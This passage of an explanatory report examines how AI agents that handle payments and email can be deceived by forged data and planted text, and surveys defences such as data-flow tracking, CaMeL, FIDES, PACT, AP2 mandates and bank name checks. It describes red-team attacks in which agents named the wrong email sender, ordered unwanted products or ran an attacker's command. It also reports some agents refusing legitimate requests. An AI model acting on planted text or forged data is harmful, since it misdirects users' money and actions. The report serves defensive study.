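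The researchers first tested six models on their own, using 157 test cases built from emails, calendar entries, code discussions, web pages and similar material. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who sent an email. Forged data led them to give the attacker's answer in 31.3–43.3% of attacks on JSON records and 33.3–100% of attacks on web pages, depending on the model. The percentages are consistent with about 67 JSON attacks and only 15 web attacks per model, so the web figures are rough.

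Attackers have long inserted punctuation into data to confuse software. The usual remedy is to mark the inserted characters so that the software ignores them, but this doesn't work well here because the models also misread marked characters, and even characters that aren't part of the format.

Choi and colleagues then attacked an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, messaging and travel tools. The agent followed 0.2% of 935 injected instructions, but 49.1% of 108 attacks with forged data succeeded. An agent can therefore resist almost all injected instructions and still be easy to deceive about who supplied a value. Only nine of the 108 attacks were in the banking tasks, so the result is limited evidence about payments.

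The attack also worked on real products. When an attacker's email included a forged message, the email assistants in ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender. Text in a product review led three browser agents to click a button the user had not asked them to click. Coding agents ran a stranger's command after mistaking it for advice from the project's maintainer. The researchers carried out these attacks themselves and reported them to the companies. No victims are known.

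### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have replaced all six that Choi and colleagues tested, and the evidence on the newer models is mixed. In a July 2026 blog post, *Agent Data Injection*, Choi reports that the browser attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.8. In that demonstration, the user asked the agent to summarise a page's reviews, and the agent ordered a product the user didn't want.

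*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that forging source tags made little difference. An attacker planted a false warning to make agents abandon a legitimate task, in some cases with a forged tag stating that the warning came from a trusted source. With the forged tag, DeepSeek V4 Pro abandoned the task in 0% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 7% and GPT-5.4 in 20%. With truthful tags, the figures were 0%, 0% and 27%. But *The Envelope Layer* (2026) found that a realistic forged label raised the rate at which a Claude model went along with an untrusted message from 13% to 52%, even though the model's standing instructions described incoming content as untrusted.

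A possible explanation is that the agents in the first study could check the warning against authoritative data held elsewhere, which the records of their runs show they did. An agent that has only the email can't do this.

Developers can also tell the model where each piece of text came from, using a header that outsiders can't write. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models use this information. Each of its 135 scenarios has two versions that differ in a single fact. In one scenario, a memo asks the agent to email a client list to a colleague, and the header attributes the memo either to a verified member of staff or to an unverified outsider. The agent should comply in the first case and refuse in the second.

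Without source headers or a list of the user's permissions, the models carried out the request in both versions of 55% of the scenarios. The two versions looked identical to them, so they got both right in 5.8%, which is about chance. With the headers and the list, they got both right in 49%. Most remaining errors were refusals of legitimate requests, often because the material seemed sensitive. Accurate labels help a model, but a firm shouldn't rely on the model to enforce them.

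Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 450 tasks, changing a claim's stated source from trusted to untrusted altered the model's action in at most 5.4% of cases. In some of the other cases, the model may have ignored the claim regardless of its source, but the researchers found that untrusted claims still influenced the models' actions.

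### Tracking a value from the invoice to the payment

The alternative is for software outside the model to record where values came from and enforce the rule itself. This is called *data-flow tracking*. In the invoice case it has three steps:

1. **Label each value when it arrives.** The owner's request and the firm's verified records get the label "trusted". The text of the invoice gets "untrusted", because anyone could have written it.
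2. **Carry the label through every operation.** A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them was. When a model extracts 00-33-44, 87654321 from the invoice, the number is untrusted. It stays untrusted if the agent removes the hyphens, saves the number in a file and reads it back next week.
3. **Check the label before acting.** The payment tool has a rule that the account number must be trusted, so the software refuses the payment.

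A forged email record inside an email's body doesn't get past this check, because the software labelled the whole body when it fetched the email. Everything in the body keeps that label, however convincing it looks to the model.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) writes the combining rule as T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, where T means trusted, U means untrusted and ⊔ combines two labels. A more detailed version labels each value with the set of people who could have written it, and labels a combined value with the union of those sets. If the owner wrote one value and the supplier wrote the other, the result is labelled with both, because either of them may have affected it.

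The second step is difficult when the operation is a language model. Nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context affected an output, so the cautious approach is to treat everything a model writes after reading an untrusted email as untrusted. But an agent under this rule can't pay anybody once it has opened one such email. When Costa and colleagues applied the rule to an ordinary agent built on GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

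### Two designs that keep the main model away from the invoice

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, both avoid this problem by using two models. The main model decides which tools to use but doesn't read untrusted text. A second, *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools, reads that text instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to a pattern that Simon Willison described in 2023.

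In CaMeL, the main model turns the user's request into a short program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the language as a restricted form of Python, with a check on the origin of the data at each tool call. If the owner asks the agent to pay Harbour Print's £640 invoice, a simplified program might be:

```
invoice = find_invoice("Harbour Print")        # untrusted
account = extract("account number", invoice)   # untrusted
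pay(account, 640.00)                           # refused
```

The quarantined model runs the "extract" step. Hidden text in the invoice can make that model return the wrong number, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the label. If the second line looked up the stored account for supplier 114 instead, the value would be trusted and the payment would go through.

FIDES lets the main model plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it and gives the main model only a name for it, such as "email_0.body". The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the text. If the next step depends on the email's contents, the main model can query the quarantined model and limit the possible answers, for example to yes or no on whether the email contains an invoice. That answer could be wrong, but it can't contain persuasive text or an account number.

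With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that the researchers counted as real after reviewing the results by hand. This was partly due to the test's design, because they labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it has to decide for itself which fields outsiders can write to.

Each field in a record needs its own source label, because a single record can contain text from different sources. In Blue41's test of a banking app, the transaction records came from the bank's own systems, but the payer had written the reference text. Labeling the whole record "trusted" would have let the attack in that text through.

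Labels can also miss an attack that tricks the agent into choosing the wrong genuine value. Hidden text in an invoice might persuade the agent to pay a dishonest supplier who is already in the firm's records, such as supplier 207. The account number would have a trusted label even though an outsider had chosen the payee. To catch such attacks, the system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tracks everything that influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. It would treat the choice of supplier 207 as untrusted and stop the payment.

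### Checking one argument at a time

A tool call usually has several *arguments*, the individual values passed to the tool, and they don't all need the same protection. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the content of the email has to come from the page, but the address should not. Blocking any call that contains untrusted content would make this task impossible, while allowing untrusted content in every argument could send the email to an address taken from the page.

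*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, which gives each argument a role. Account numbers, recipients and web addresses are "targets", and message text is "content". Each role requires a minimum level of trust, so text from an untrusted web page can fill the body of an email but not the address line. The reference text on a payment would also be content.

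Fan and colleagues present this as an advance on CaMeL and FIDES, which they say check each call only as a whole. That seems unfair to FIDES, since Costa and colleagues give almost the same example, in which a message's recipient must be trusted but its text need not be. The more useful contribution is probably the attempt to assign roles and labels automatically, so that a firm doesn't have to write them for every tool.

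PACT's automatic version isn't yet reliable enough for payments. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right source 77.4% of the time. PACT treats doubtful cases as untrusted, so many of the mistakes will block harmless actions, but some could let a false account through. For a handful of payment tools, having a person write the rules would be safer.

In AgentDojo, PACT blocked every attack on the three strongest models tested and completed 38.1–46.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 28.9–30.9% for CaMeL. The improvement in usefulness looks real, but the evidence for better security is much weaker because there were only 27 attacks, and the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of them. Fan and colleagues also published before the work on forged data, so they could not test PACT against forged data.

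Santos-Grueiro allows a narrow exception for values that must come from untrusted text. A small piece of trusted code checks the value and approves it for one argument only. The firm's payment code already does something like this when it matches order PO-2291 to supplier 114. The approval covers the order number but not the account number beside it.

*PIPES* (2026) adds a ranking of sources, so text from a less trusted source can't override data from a more trusted one. Under that rule, an invoice could supply an account number, at least as a proposal, for a supplier with none on record, but it couldn't replace a number the firm had verified.

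*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these systems, records a separate origin for each argument and compares the effect of a call with what the user asked for. In tests on eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It completed ordinary tasks at a rate at most three percentage points below an undefended agent's, a much smaller drop than CaMeL's. However, Li and colleagues proved their guarantees for a strict version of the system and tested a looser one, which can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked. Most of the protection came from comparing the effect with the user's request, which suggests that a clear record of what the owner authorised is at least as valuable as a record of where the data came from.

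### What each defence costs

Choi and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-5.2 against the same 108 forged-data attacks. They also measured how many of AgentDojo's 96 ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Per-action policies (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
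| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that screens incoming text for injected instructions, detected none of the 108 attacks, because forged data contains no instructions and can look exactly like a normal record. A second filter, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of the attacks outright because the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

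*Random tags* make the real fields hard to imitate. Software adds an unpredictable code to each field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and the model is told to trust only fields with the right code. An attacker who writes the email in advance can't know the code. In tests of the six models on their own, the tags cut successful attacks on JSON records to 3% or less.

The tags did worse with a full agent because some tasks don't depend on a particular field. Suppose the owner asks how much the firm has paid Harbour Print this year, and an attacker has hidden a fake payment in the reference text of a real one. The model adds up everything in the list that looks like a payment. It doesn't need to look for a field with the right tag, so it includes the fake payment in the total. A firm could avoid this by using ordinary code to calculate the total, since the code would treat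 the fake payment as part of the reference text.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. A model writes the list from the user's request and updates it as the agent learns more. Software compares each new list with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but someone has to approve any change that adds them. In the developers' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of instruction attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%.

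It was much less effective against forged data, with 22.2% of attacks succeeding, because it helps only when the list restricts the value that the attacker has forged. A permission to "send a message to anyone" doesn't protect against a forged recipient. Automatic narrowing could make things worse. If the agent looks up a colleague's address and reads a forged one, the updated list might permit messages only to the forged address, and nobody would have to approve the change.

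CaMeL's strict mode was the only defence that stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 for the undefended agent. CaMeL's normal mode doesn't track how untrusted data affects the choice of steps, and 23.1% of attacks succeeded against it, barely fewer than the 25.0% that succeeded when CaMeL used its two models without any labels.

Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. The software didn't pass on the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result. In the program above, the account number would have lost its label on the second line, and the payment would have gone through on the third. The normal mode might do far better with the bug fixed, so these results don't show whether complete protection requires giving up as much as the strict mode does.

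A firm may also lose fewer useful tasks to these defenses than the benchmark implies. Costa and colleagues found that many of the AgentDojo banking tasks FIDES failed require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example by scheduling a payment. FIDES refused, as its designers intended, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a failure. A firm would want that refusal, because the agent shouldn't pay an account just because a document includes its number. Some of the tasks that strict CaMeL failed are probably similar, although Choi and colleagues give only the total.

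It makes sense for a small firm to strictly track the origin of only the few tool-call arguments that decide who receives money, data or trust. Little harm is done if an untrusted invoice influences the wording of a polite reply.

### A correct label on a false value

A label records the channel through which a value arrived. If a fraudster sends a false account number from Harbour Print's real mailbox, the label will correctly show that the number came from that mailbox. Data-flow tracking would then let the payment through if the firm had decided to trust everything sent from a known supplier's address.

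An agent that follows its labels perfectly will still be wrong whenever a trusted source is wrong, and that includes the firm's own records. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, forging a tag had little effect, but when the attacker changed the authoritative record, the three models abandoned the task in 93–100% of cases, which was the right decision given what the record contained.

So a firm has to be strict about what earns a trusted label. An account number should get one because the bookkeeper confirmed it by calling a stored phone number, and not because of the address it came from. (A digital signature, which the sender makes outside the agent, can be stronger evidence of origin than an email address, but it too leaves open whether the signed number is right.)

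### Why asking the user didn't help

Several of the products that Choi and colleagues attacked ask the user for confirmation before acting. These prompts didn't prevent the attacks, because they either left out information the user needed or repeated the attacker's version of events.

Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates the user's browser, asked for permission to click on the shopping site without showing which button it would press, so a click on "Buy Now" looked the same as a click to read more reviews. Claude Code, a coding agent, asked to install a package that it described as the maintainer's suggestion. The suggestion came from the attacker, but the model had mistaken the attacker for the maintainer and repeated that mistake in the description it wrote. In a third case, the agent reviewed a harmless change that the attacker had invented, then asked for approval to merge the real,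 malicious one. The prompt showed the number of the proposed change but nothing about its contents.

Choi and colleagues judged these prompts by examining them and didn't measure how often people approve them. Some users would have checked the original page, but a user who has to repeat the agent's work before every approval gains little from the agent. Costa and colleagues also warn that people who see many such prompts get tired of them and stop reading.

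Referring doubtful cases to a person has the same weakness if a model writes the explanation. The filter that checks actions against the user's request flagged 14 of the 108 attacks for human review, but only one of its explanations identified the forged data as the problem. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, which could easily have misdirected the reviewer.

A better prompt would come from the software that keeps the labels, with no text from the model. For the December invoice, it could be: "Account 00-33-44, 87654321 comes from the text of an email. The account on record for supplier 114 is 00-11-22, 12345678, confirmed on 27 November." The bookkeeper can then see that the account number is new and that only the email supports it. None of these studies tested a prompt like this, so we don't know how many people would still click "approve". This prompt would at least give them the facts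 that the prompts in Choi and colleagues' attacks left out.

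## What does a digital signature on an identifier prove?

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular key signed a particular text, but not that the text is true. Even if the December invoice had a valid signature from Harbour Print, the firm would need some other reason to believe that account 00-33-44, 87654321 belongs to Harbour Print.

A signer has two linked keys. The *private key*, which only the signer should hold, produces a signature from a text. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the result:

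```
signature = Sign(private key, text)
Verify(public key, text, signature) = true or false
```

If someone changes one digit of the account number after signing, the signature check fails. In a sound scheme, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes. But the check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, and none of these comes from a bank. A signature on "our account is 00-33-44, 87654321" therefore passes whether or not the statement is true.

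It's easy to run three separate claims together:

- This key signed this text.
- The key belongs to Harbour Print.
- The account belongs to Harbour Print.

Verifying a digital signature shows only whether a particular key signed the text. To know whose key it is, the firm needs a copy of the public key that it obtained safely, or someone it trusts to vouch for the key. The firm ultimately depends on the bank that runs the account to know whose account it is.

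Control of some identifiers is easier to prove than control of a bank account. An ordinary wallet address is computed from a public key, so anyone who can sign with the matching private key controls the address. Web certificates provide similar evidence for domains, because an authority issues one only after checking that the applicant controls the domain. But neither proves who the owner is. A fraudster can easily prove control of their own wallet or lookalike domain.

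### Signed emails, DNS records and phone calls

The most common signature on business email is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending mail server signs the message, normally including any attachments, with a key for its domain, and the recipient's server looks up the public key in the DNS. A stranger who puts Harbour Print's address in the "From" line can't produce Harbour Print's signature. (DKIM alone lets any domain sign, whatever the "From" line contains. A companion standard, DMARC, checks that the two match.)

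In the invoice case, a DKIM pass is not evidence about the account number. If the fraudster has access to the supplier's real mailbox, the supplier's server signs the false invoice like any other email, and DKIM passes. It also passes for a lookalike domain, since the fraudster can publish a key for a domain they own. A failed check is a reason for suspicion, although some genuine emails fail because a forwarding service has altered them.

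Signed DNS records can help an SSH client, which otherwise has no way to recognise a false key on its first connection. A domain owner can publish the fingerprint of a server's key in a DNS record called SSHFP, and the client can compare it with the key the server presents. This is secure only if the owner has signed the domain's records with DNSSEC. APNIC's *Improving SSH's security with SSHFP DNS records* (2022) explains that an attacker can otherwise forge the DNS answer. The article found SSHFP records on only about 1 in 10,000 domains, and DNSSEC protected fewer than half of those records.

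In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer reached SSH servers at 3,267 German domain addresses that published a fingerprint. Half of these (1,638) were insecure, 1,201 because they had no DNSSEC and 437 because the published fingerprint didn't match the server's key. The researchers notified 518 domain owners, but only 27% fixed the problem. Most of the mismatches were probably forgotten updates, so an agent that used these records would get many false alarms. If a record is unsigned, the agent should ignore it and use a pinned key or an out-of-band check.

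Phone companies in the United States and Canada sign calls under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement about the calling number, at one of three levels:

- **A:** the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number.
- **C:** it knows only where the call entered its network.

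The signature may help when someone rings the firm claiming to be Harbour Print. It doesn't help an agent choose a number to dial, because it comes with an incoming call and covers the caller's number. A scam call centre that rents its number in the ordinary way can also qualify for level A, since the phone company vouches for the right to use the number, not for what the caller says.

### What Google's AP2 signs

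Agent payment protocols sign much more of the transaction. The most detailed is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who has to check what. When the user is present to approve a purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent gets a list of payment methods from a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, and selects one.
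3. The agent drafts two documents called *mandates*. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method.
4. Software that no language model controls shows both mandates to the user, obtains approval and signs them. It uses either the user's key or the agent provider's.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
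6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate. Each signs a receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart undetected. In the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that AP2 works with, the checkout mandate must also contain the merchant's signature, so the later signature covers the earlier one.

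A user who will be away at the time of purchase approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of allowed payees. The signed limits include the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check them against the limits.

The mandates don't include the payee's bank account. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the payee field contains the merchant's identifier, its name and optionally its website. This is sensible for card payments, because the merchant's payment processor already has the merchant's account details. The agent never has to choose an account number, just as it doesn't when it asks the firm's payment code to pay supplier 114. The link between merchant and account depends on the checks the processor made when it took the merchant on.

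AP2 would help less with a £640 bank transfer to Harbour Print. Real-time bank transfers are still on its roadmap. The specification doesn't prescribe what the merchant's signed cart contains, so a supplier could include its account number. But the signature would show only that the supplier's key had signed the number, and a fraudster with access to the supplier's systems might be able to use the same key.

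The merchant's identifier can also be missing. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, gave AP2's Python software a list of allowed payees with the merchant's identifier left blank. The software compared names and websites instead, and accepted a different merchant that had copied both. Later stages of a real payment might catch this. Still, the identifier is easy to leave out, because AP2's documentation lists it as required but omits it from an example of an allowed-payee list. A firm should reject any entry without an identifier, for the same reason that it files suppliers under their company numbers.

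### Valid signatures on bad decisions

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signatures are meant to limit the damage. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early red-team study of AP2, points out that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the product listings, tool results and messages that shape a mandate are also unsigned.

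Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this by adding text to the product descriptions that AP2's sample shopping agent read. They tried three attacks:

| What the added text did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to fetch another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials |
| Told the agent to alter the cart, for example by raising a price | 56% of 50 trials |
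| Falsely claimed, for example, that the cheaper product had been discontinued | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The first attack works before there is a mandate to sign, because the agent asks for payment methods first. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and was still working on a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

These rates are close to a worst case for attacks that give instructions, because the researchers reworded those attacks over three rounds to make them more effective and tested them on small, cheap models. But the false claims also worked on larger models, succeeding 67.1% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.1% with GPT-5.5. They succeeded only 1.2% of the time with Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or decline to recommend the unfamiliar product.

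The invoice in our case works the same way as those false claims. The notice at the bottom is a claim that the supplier has changed banks, not an instruction, so training an agent to ignore instructions in documents won't help.

Louck and colleagues also tried presenting a different payee, a higher price or an extra item as a fact about the transaction. Nearly all of the 27 models they tested carried such changes into the cart, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed them out to the user. When the researchers applied AP2's check for allowed payees, it rejected all 634 of the redirected payments that had got past the models. This is good evidence for pinning, although the result isn't surprising because the attacker's identifier was never on the list. The check has to be switched on, and AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present doesn't set any limits on payees, so only the user might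 notice the change.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI and Stripe

Other companies' schemes mostly help a merchant or a bank decide whether to trust an agent, but the firm's agent needs to decide whether to trust a payee.

In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, for example, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell an approved agent from an unknown bot. By June 2026, Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog.

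Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what a user authorised. Louck and colleagues describe it as proof after the fact, which can help settle a dispute but can't stop a bad payment. The same blog reports that in May 2026 both Verifiable Intent and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, so the two may converge.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives the agent a payment token that expires and is valid only for one merchant, one checkout session and a limited amount, so a thief couldn't use it to pay someone else. But ACP makes signatures on the agent's requests optional. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled a server behind the encrypted connection could alter an unsigned request, because there would be no signature to reveal the change.

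In x402, a protocol for paying in cryptocurrency over the web, a server replies to an agent's request with a price and a sensitive identifier, the wallet address to pay. The agent then signs a payment to that address. Jiang and colleagues tested three implementations, and all three would prepare a payment without first checking that the terms came from the intended server. An attacker would still have to get false terms to the agent, which an encrypted connection normally prevents. Even so, an agent that pays the same service regularly should pin that service's wallet address.

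| Scheme | What it mainly establishes | What determines where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 (card payments) | The user approved this cart, or set limits that it meets | The merchant's payment processor |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | What the user authorised | The merchant's payment processor |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent is an approved one | The merchant's payment processor |
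| OpenAI and Stripe's ACP | The token is valid for this merchant, session and amount | The merchant's payment provider |
| x402 | The payer signed a payment to this address | The wallet address in the server's reply |

Jiang and colleagues found 40 new problems across AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol, MPP. Most are gaps in specifications or sample code, and the researchers don't claim to have broken live payment systems. The protocols are changing quickly, so some of the gaps may soon be closed.

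### Would a complete record have helped?

When a payment goes wrong, accurate records may not be enough to work out what happened. In an August Fortune article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service all have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the user's instruction.

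Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record of the task and its limits, and that every request include a reference to it. The retailer would check the limits before accepting the order. Luitel says AP2 does some of this but doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. The AP2 specification puts dispute resolution and evidence retention outside its scope. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require evidence that links different companies' systems.

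The gap Luitel describes is real, but the shirt is a weak example against AP2 because a merchant that follows AP2 must receive a signed checkout mandate before completing an order, and this user never approved one. The problem is more serious when an agent shops through a standing login, because the retailer sees only that the login is valid.

A perfect record wouldn't have protected the firm from the false invoice either. It would show that the owner had authorised payments to Harbour Print and that the account number came from an email in December. That could help decide who should bear the loss, but only after the money had gone.

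### Who vouches for an agent or a company?

Harbour Print might eventually send its invoices through its own agent. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, an agent describes itself in an *agent card*, a file containing its name, its operator and what it can do. The operator can sign the card. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that this signature protects the card from alteration but that A2A leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols. A fraudster can therefore write a card for "Harbour Print Accounts" and sign it with a new key, and the signature will pass.

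The firm needs a third party to vouch for the key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested this in a simulation where organisations issued certificates to their own agents. Some attackers used certificates from an issuer that the other organisations didn't recognise. When the software checked only that the key was real, 56% of these attacks failed, because some models happened to refuse the request. When the software also checked the issuer, all the attacks failed.

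In the same simulation, each issuer could vouch only for its own organisation, which is stricter than the rule for web certificates.

Checking the issuer doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a genuine partner, as with the supplier's mailbox. Only 37% of such attacks failed when the software couldn't revoke the partner's certificates, compared with 93% when it could. But revocation depends on someone noticing the takeover, and the firm may be the first victim.

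For companies, the most developed credential is probably the vLEI. It is a digital version of the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees these codes, accredits issuers, who check the identity of a company and its representatives before giving the company a credential. The company can then have credentials issued to people in particular roles. A change of bank details from Harbour Print might arrive with a chain of signatures showing that GLEIF had accredited the issuer, the issuer had checked the company, and the company had authorised its accounts manager to sign.

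A change signed with the accounts manager's vLEI credential would be much better evidence than DKIM, because a fraudster who had broken into the supplier's mailbox couldn't sign it without also getting the manager's key. But the signature still wouldn't show that the account belongs to Harbour Print, since the manager could be dishonest or could have been tricked into signing. To check who owns the account, the firm would need to ask a bank, usually through a name check. Few small suppliers are likely to have a vLEI, so for now the firm can't require one without losing suppliers.

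### Replacing the keys themselves

A firm that uses signatures has to store the public keys it trusts. It will probably have to replace many of them eventually, because a large enough quantum computer could forge both ECDSA signatures, which AP2's mandates use, and RSA signatures, which DKIM usually uses.

In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Suppliers and payment companies will probably adopt them at different times, so a firm may have to store both old and new kinds of key for a while.

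As with the DNS root key, the safest time to change a supplier's key is while the old one is still secure, because the supplier can use it to sign the new one. This no longer works once attackers can forge the old key's signatures. Publishing the new key on a website protected by web certificates, as GitHub did in 2023, may not work either if the certificates use the same broken algorithm. A phone call to a stored number doesn't depend on the supplier's signing key, so the firm should keep a number on file for recovery.

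Old signatures may also lose their value as evidence. If anyone could forge a 2026 signature in 2029, a saved mandate from 2026 would no longer prove who approved a payment, unless the firm could show that the document existed before forgery became possible. Firms that may need old mandates in a dispute should get independent timestamps for them now.

Fraudsters are likely to exploit the changeover. While companies are switching, messages announcing a supplier's new signing keys will often be genuine, and people may get used to accepting them. A firm's agent should treat a new key like a new bank account and not rely on it until it has confirmed the key using the old key or an out-of-band check. It should never accept a new key and new bank details from the same unverified message.

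## What does a bank's name check catch, and who bears the loss when it fails?

A bank's name check catches a false account number when the account holder's name differs from the name the payer entered. It misses a fraudster who gets the payer to enter the name on the fraudster's own account. Who bears the loss depends on the country, whether the bank met its obligations, and who was deceived. Nobody has settled how these rules apply when an AI agent is deceived.

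### How the check works

For most of the history of electronic transfers, banks sent money to the account number and ignored the name. Britain began to change this in 2020 with Confirmation of Payee. Fire's *Three months of Confirmation of Payee*, by a payment company that takes part in the scheme, describes the exchange between banks, which works roughly like this:

1. The payer enters a name, sort code and account number.
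2. The payer's bank sends all three to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank checks that the details are correct and the account is open, then compares the name with the account holder's.
4. The payer sees the answer before any money moves.

A bank's name check returns one of four answers. A *match* means the name agrees with the one on the account. With a *close match*, the payer also sees the registered name. *No match* means the names differ. *Unavailable* is the hardest to interpret. According to Finastra's *Streamlining Financial Transactions* (2025), it can mean that the request timed out, the account holder opted out of the service, or the account doesn't exist.

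Pay.UK, which runs Britain's retail payment systems, also operates the scheme. Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee* says the six largest banking groups had to adopt the check by June 2020. By March 2024 the scheme had handled two billion requests from more than 100 organisations, according to Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee reaches two billion checks* (2024).

The EU's version, Verification of Payee, returns the same four results. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), banks must provide it at no added cost for both ordinary and instant euro transfers. PwC Legal notes that banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027 to offer it, and that payers can still choose to go ahead after being warned of a close match or no match.

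American law doesn't require banks to compare the payee's name with the name on the account. Some banks and data companies sell account checks, but a firm can't assume that the bank receiving its transfer has checked the name.

### False alarms, and payments nobody checks

Worldline, which supplies the matching software, reported 61% matches, 25% close matches and 14% no matches in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*. These figures come from the first day or so of the EU check, when banks were still adjusting their systems, and the rates may have improved since.

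Almost all of those mismatches must have come from honest payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 goes to a fraudster (an invented figure), and the check returns "no match" for all of those payments and for 14% of genuine ones. Only about one "no match" in 140 would then be a fraud.

*Verification of Payee*, from the Euro Banking Association, an industry group separate from the EU's banking authority, lists some causes of mismatches. A supplier may use an alias, a bank's system may cut off a long name, or a company may collect money for others through sub-accounts that the check doesn't cover. Banks also have no standard rule for how similar two names must be, so the same pair can produce different results at different banks. The association warns that frequent mismatches lead customers to ignore later warnings, as happened with SSH key warnings.

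Many business payments are made without a name check. EU rules let businesses opt out when they submit payments in bulk, and Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* shows that most of the bank's customers who send payment files do. From October 2025 to January 2026, they opted out for 76–84% of files of ordinary euro transfers and 67–81% of files of instant ones. An agent that pays suppliers in a monthly batch could easily be sending unchecked payments without its owner knowing.

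A firm can get around this by running the check when it adds a supplier or changes a supplier's details, before any payment is due. Some banks offer the check through an API. FF News' *NatWest and SurePay partner to launch Confirmation of Payee for HMRC* describes an API that lets the British tax authority check large numbers of payees outside the payment process.

### Has it reduced fraud?

The clearest improvement is in payments sent to the wrong account by mistake. Pay.UK reports a 53% fall in the rate of claims under Credit Payment Recovery, the process banks use to get this money back. Name checks probably caused much of this fall. They should catch many mistyped account numbers, because the wrong account almost always belongs to someone with a different name.

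The evidence on fraud is weaker. Losses from invoice and mandate scams fell by 40% between 2020 and 2025, according to UK Finance, while the check spread to more banks. But other fraud controls were also introduced in those years, and new refund rules from October 2024 gave banks a reason to look harder for criminals' accounts. Without similar unchecked payments to compare against, we can't tell how much of the fall the name check caused. Some criminals will also have moved to frauds where the name matches.

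### What a match leaves open

The December invoice lists account 00-33-44, 87654321 for the firm's payment. Whether the check helps depends on who holds that account and which name the firm sends. The table gives some invented possibilities.

| Who holds the new account | Name from the firm's record ("Harbour Print Ltd") | Name from the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Print Ltd, which has changed banks | Match | Match |
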